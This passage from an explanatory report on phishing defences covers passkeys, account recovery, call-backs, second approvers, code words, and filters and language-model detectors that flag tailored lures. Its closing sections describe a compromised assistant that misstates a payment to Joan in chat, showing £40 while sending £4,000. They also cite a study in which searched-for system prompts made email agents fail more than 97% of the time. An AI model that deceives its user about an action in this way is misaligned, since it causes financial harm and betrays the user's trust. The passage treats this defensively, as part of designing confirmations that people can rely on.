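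The mechanism is a better reason for confidence than the result of zero. The 2019 result should still hold for lures written by newer models, because the mechanism depends on the domain, which better writing doesn't change.

### Fallbacks and recovery

*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviewed attacks on passkeys and rated their difficulty. To attack the passkey itself, a criminal needed malware on the victim's device, access to the device, or to be within Bluetooth range. Bypassing the passkey was easy if the site still accepted passwords, because a fake page could show an error and ask for the password instead. Someone who gets in that way can also register their own passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password.

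Most sites with passkeys have this weakness. Bhardwaj and Sastry found passkey support on 9,397 of the 100,000 most popular websites, though they couldn't examine about 22,000 of them. Sites mostly offered passkeys alongside passwords, and many supported them only through another company's login, such as "Sign in with Google".

Attackers can also try to get in through account recovery, by posing as a user who has lost all their devices. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its sign-in service for organisations would stop accepting security questions for password resets from January 2027, because attackers can guess the answers or trick people into revealing them. Users of the service who have lost every sign-in method can now recover their accounts with a government identity document and a face check.

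In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access after someone lost a passkey. This doesn't show that they would turn away an impostor who claimed to have lost one.

Many passkeys sync between devices through a provider such as Apple or Google. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) points out that synced passkeys still resist phishing, but their security also depends on how well the provider protects the user's account. Unit 42, a security research team, showed that malware already on a computer can misuse recovery procedures to take over accounts that use synced passkeys.

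Passkeys seem to save time in ordinary use. The FIDO Alliance, which exists to promote passkeys, reports in its *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) that signing in takes 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with traditional methods that combine a password with another check.

The bigger problem arises when users don't have their device. In a Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when asked for it. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* explains that nobody who failed a strong check was offered a weaker one. This stopped attackers from choosing the easiest check, but it could also lock out the account's owner. A spare security key would reduce that risk without giving attackers an easier way in.

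### Calling back, second approvers and code words

A passkey protects Joan's account, but it can't stop her from paying a false invoice or telling a caller something confidential. For such requests, she needs an out-of-band check through a channel the sender doesn't control.

Google's figures show that a separate device helps but can still fail. A code sent by text message goes to the real user's phone, but it doesn't protect the user who enters it into the attacker's page. A phone prompt has no code to copy, which may be why prompts blocked more attacks. A prompt can still fail if the user expects to be signing in and approves it.

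Those figures concern sign-ins. For payments and personal requests, the case for the usual checks rests on reasoning about how they work.

Whether **calling back** works depends on where the number comes from. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's email account can't answer if Joan calls the number in last year's contract, but probably will if she calls the one on the new invoice. The closest evidence is the ViKing phone experiment, in which all 48 participants who put the caller off kept the secret. But the researchers hadn't asked anyone to call back, so the experiment doesn't show how often that check succeeds.

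A second approver is a stronger check when they have separate evidence. Suppose two finance officers would each approve 20% of fraudulent payments. If they judge independently, 4% get through (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second officer sees only a note that the first has checked the invoice, and approves 90% of the fraudulent payments that come with such a note, 18% get through (0.2 × 0.9). The second officer should therefore make the call to the supplier, or at least see the original request.

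**Code words** work only while they stay secret. A family can agree on a word in person and ask for it when someone rings in distress, so nobody has to judge whether the voice is a clone. But anyone who tricks a relative into saying the word can use it on the next call. If the family agrees on the word by email, they also share it with any AI assistant that reads their inboxes.

Whether a call is worth making depends on the amount. At the average American wage, a ten-minute call costs $5.76. Reported losses from business email compromise average about $123,000 per complaint to the FBI, so a call that always exposed the fraud would pay for itself even if one request in 21,000 were fraudulent. At a tenth of that loss, the break-even rate would be about one in 2,100. For a $200 invoice it would be one in 35, so calling about every small bill would waste money. A call is worth making at much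 lower amounts when bank details have changed than for a routine payment to a known account.

If staff call suppliers back to check payment requests, some genuine payments will be late because the supplier doesn't answer. An employer who wants staff to make these calls has to accept the delays, even when a senior manager is demanding the money.

### What a filter looks for

A filter can remove a lure before anyone has to judge it, if the lure differs from genuine email in a way the software can measure. The tailored emails in Braunschweig differed very little, and the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949. Czybik and colleagues point out that the program reused sender names, so someone who spotted the pattern could have identified the campaign.

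Standard filters often react to technical faults, such as a wrong date or an unusual message structure. A careful sender can avoid these faults even if the email would not fool a person, so researchers have tried giving the whole email to a language model instead.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. Judging by the published rates, all ten misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. It caught all nine written by experts and all 301 written by models. But the models all worked from the same set of instructions, so their emails may have shared a style that made them easy to recognise.

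The 18 genuine emails reveal very little about false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags a share *F* of genuine email, the chance that it flags none of 18 is (1 − *F*)¹⁸:

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 18 emails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 15% | 5% |

The result is therefore compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 15%. Joan gets 10,000 emails in a working year, so a rate of 15% would mean about 1,500 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 genuine emails without a false alarm.

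### Checking who the sender claims to be

In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on tailored lures. They used a language model to write 14,672 emails to 681 researchers with public profiles, but did not send the researchers any of them. Each email appeared to come from a real organisation, 98% mentioned the target's research area, and 54% mentioned a specific publication.

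The detector PiMRef works out which organisation an email's sender claims to represent and looks up that organisation's official email domains. It raises an alarm if the sender's domain isn't among them and the email asks the reader to do something, such as follow a link. It does not assess how well the email is written.

The table applies the published rates to the 10,000 emails Joan receives in a year, assuming that ten of them are tailored lures. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 2,103 genuine emails.

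| Detector | Tailored lures caught | Genuine emails flagged | Joan's lures caught | Joan's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, a standard filter | 0.15% | 0.81% | 0 of 10 | 81 |
| Rspamd, a standard filter | 0.29% | 3.95% | 0 of 10 | 394 |
| A detector built on GPT-4 | 76.0% | 9.89% | about 8 of 10 | 988 |
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 1.19% | about 9 of 10 | 119 |

In a larger collection, PiMRef flagged 250 of 90,155 genuine emails (0.28%). At that rate, Joan would get about 28 false alarms. The collection includes email from the Enron archive, which also supplied training data, so the rate may be higher on other email. Most of the errors were newsletters that an organisation had sent through another company. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250 false alarms, so a short list of exceptions could prevent most of them.

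Liu and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had only learned the style of the lures. They rearranged the text of 500 lures while keeping the claimed sender and the personal details. PiMRef still caught 81% of these, and the GPT-4 detector caught 48%. An older machine-learning detector caught 1.6%, down from 96% on the full set.

For Joan, the main weakness is that PiMRef relies on an email making a false claim about a real organisation. The researchers discarded 5,758 of the 20,430 emails they generated because the organisations in them didn't exist. An email about an invented workshop with its own domain may contain no contradiction to find, and the Braunschweig emails came from fictitious senders. The 86.4% therefore measures how well PiMRef catches impersonation, not tailored lures in general. PiMRef would also miss a lure sent from a colleague's hijacked account, because the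 domain would be correct.

An alarm that shows the contradiction may help people decide for themselves whether an email is genuine. In a test with 20 volunteers, those who saw PiMRef's explanations judged emails more accurately and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. However, all the phishing emails were conference or journal invitations and all the genuine ones were security notices, so the test can't show whether explanations help people tell a real invitation from a fake one.

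### Confirmations an assistant cannot write

A compromised assistant can't give Joan a real second opinion on her email. Even an uncompromised assistant's results depend heavily on how someone has set it up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested email agents that made their own decisions about phishing, and under the worst instructions they failed more than 97% of the time. This isn't a typical rate, because the researchers had searched for instructions that would make the agents fail.

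Confirmations in the chat have the same problem. If the assistant writes "Pay the workshop fee of £40?" and then sends £4,000 to someone else, Joan's "yes" gives no protection. A better design, suggested by passkeys, is for the service that carries out an action to also show what it is about to do. This argument rests on how such checks work, not on an experiment with assistants.

Confirmation outside the chat matters most for actions that are costly or hard to reverse:

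| Action | Where the confirmation should appear | What it should display |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone | The bank's app | The amount, the account holder's name in the bank's records, and whether this is a first payment |
| Sending private data | The email or file service | The full address, the files, and whether the recipient is new or outside the organisation |
| Giving access to an account | The account provider | The real domain or app, and what it will be able to do |
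| Changing recovery details or adding a passkey | The account provider, on a device already in use | The old and new details |
| Deleting records permanently | The service that stores them | What will disappear, and whether anyone can restore it |

The service should take these details from the instruction it is about to carry out, not from the assistant's description. Joan's approval should cover only those details, so that a changed amount or recipient needs new approval. She also has to approve somewhere the assistant can't do it for her, such as on a phone that needs her fingerprint (unless the assistant can operate the phone too), rather than in a browser the assistant controls.

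A passkey at sign-in doesn't provide this protection, because once Joan has signed in and given the assistant access, the service may accept its later actions as hers. Microsoft warns that attackers who take over someone's identity can also use that person's agents, with all the permissions those agents already have.

If the assistant has recommended a fraudulent sensor supplier, the bank will correctly show the supplier's name and Joan will approve the payment. The confirmation shows where the money is going, but not whether the firm is legitimate. For a first payment to an unknown firm, she still needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a colleague who has bought from it or a call to a number she found herself.

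If Joan had to confirm all 100 actions the assistant takes in a week, at 20 seconds each, she would spend 33 minutes a week on confirmations and would probably grow less careful, as the students in the app-store experiment did. Confirming only five consequential actions would take her less than two minutes a week. The assistant could still draft emails, sort files, and pay familiar suppliers without confirmation, up to a payment limit that she sets in the bank's app.

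She will sometimes refuse a genuine request, perhaps because a supplier trades under a different name from the one on its bank account. She may also be away from her phone, like the 38% in Google's experiment. The service could hold the payment for a day instead of cancelling it, so she has time to ring the supplier without losing the order.
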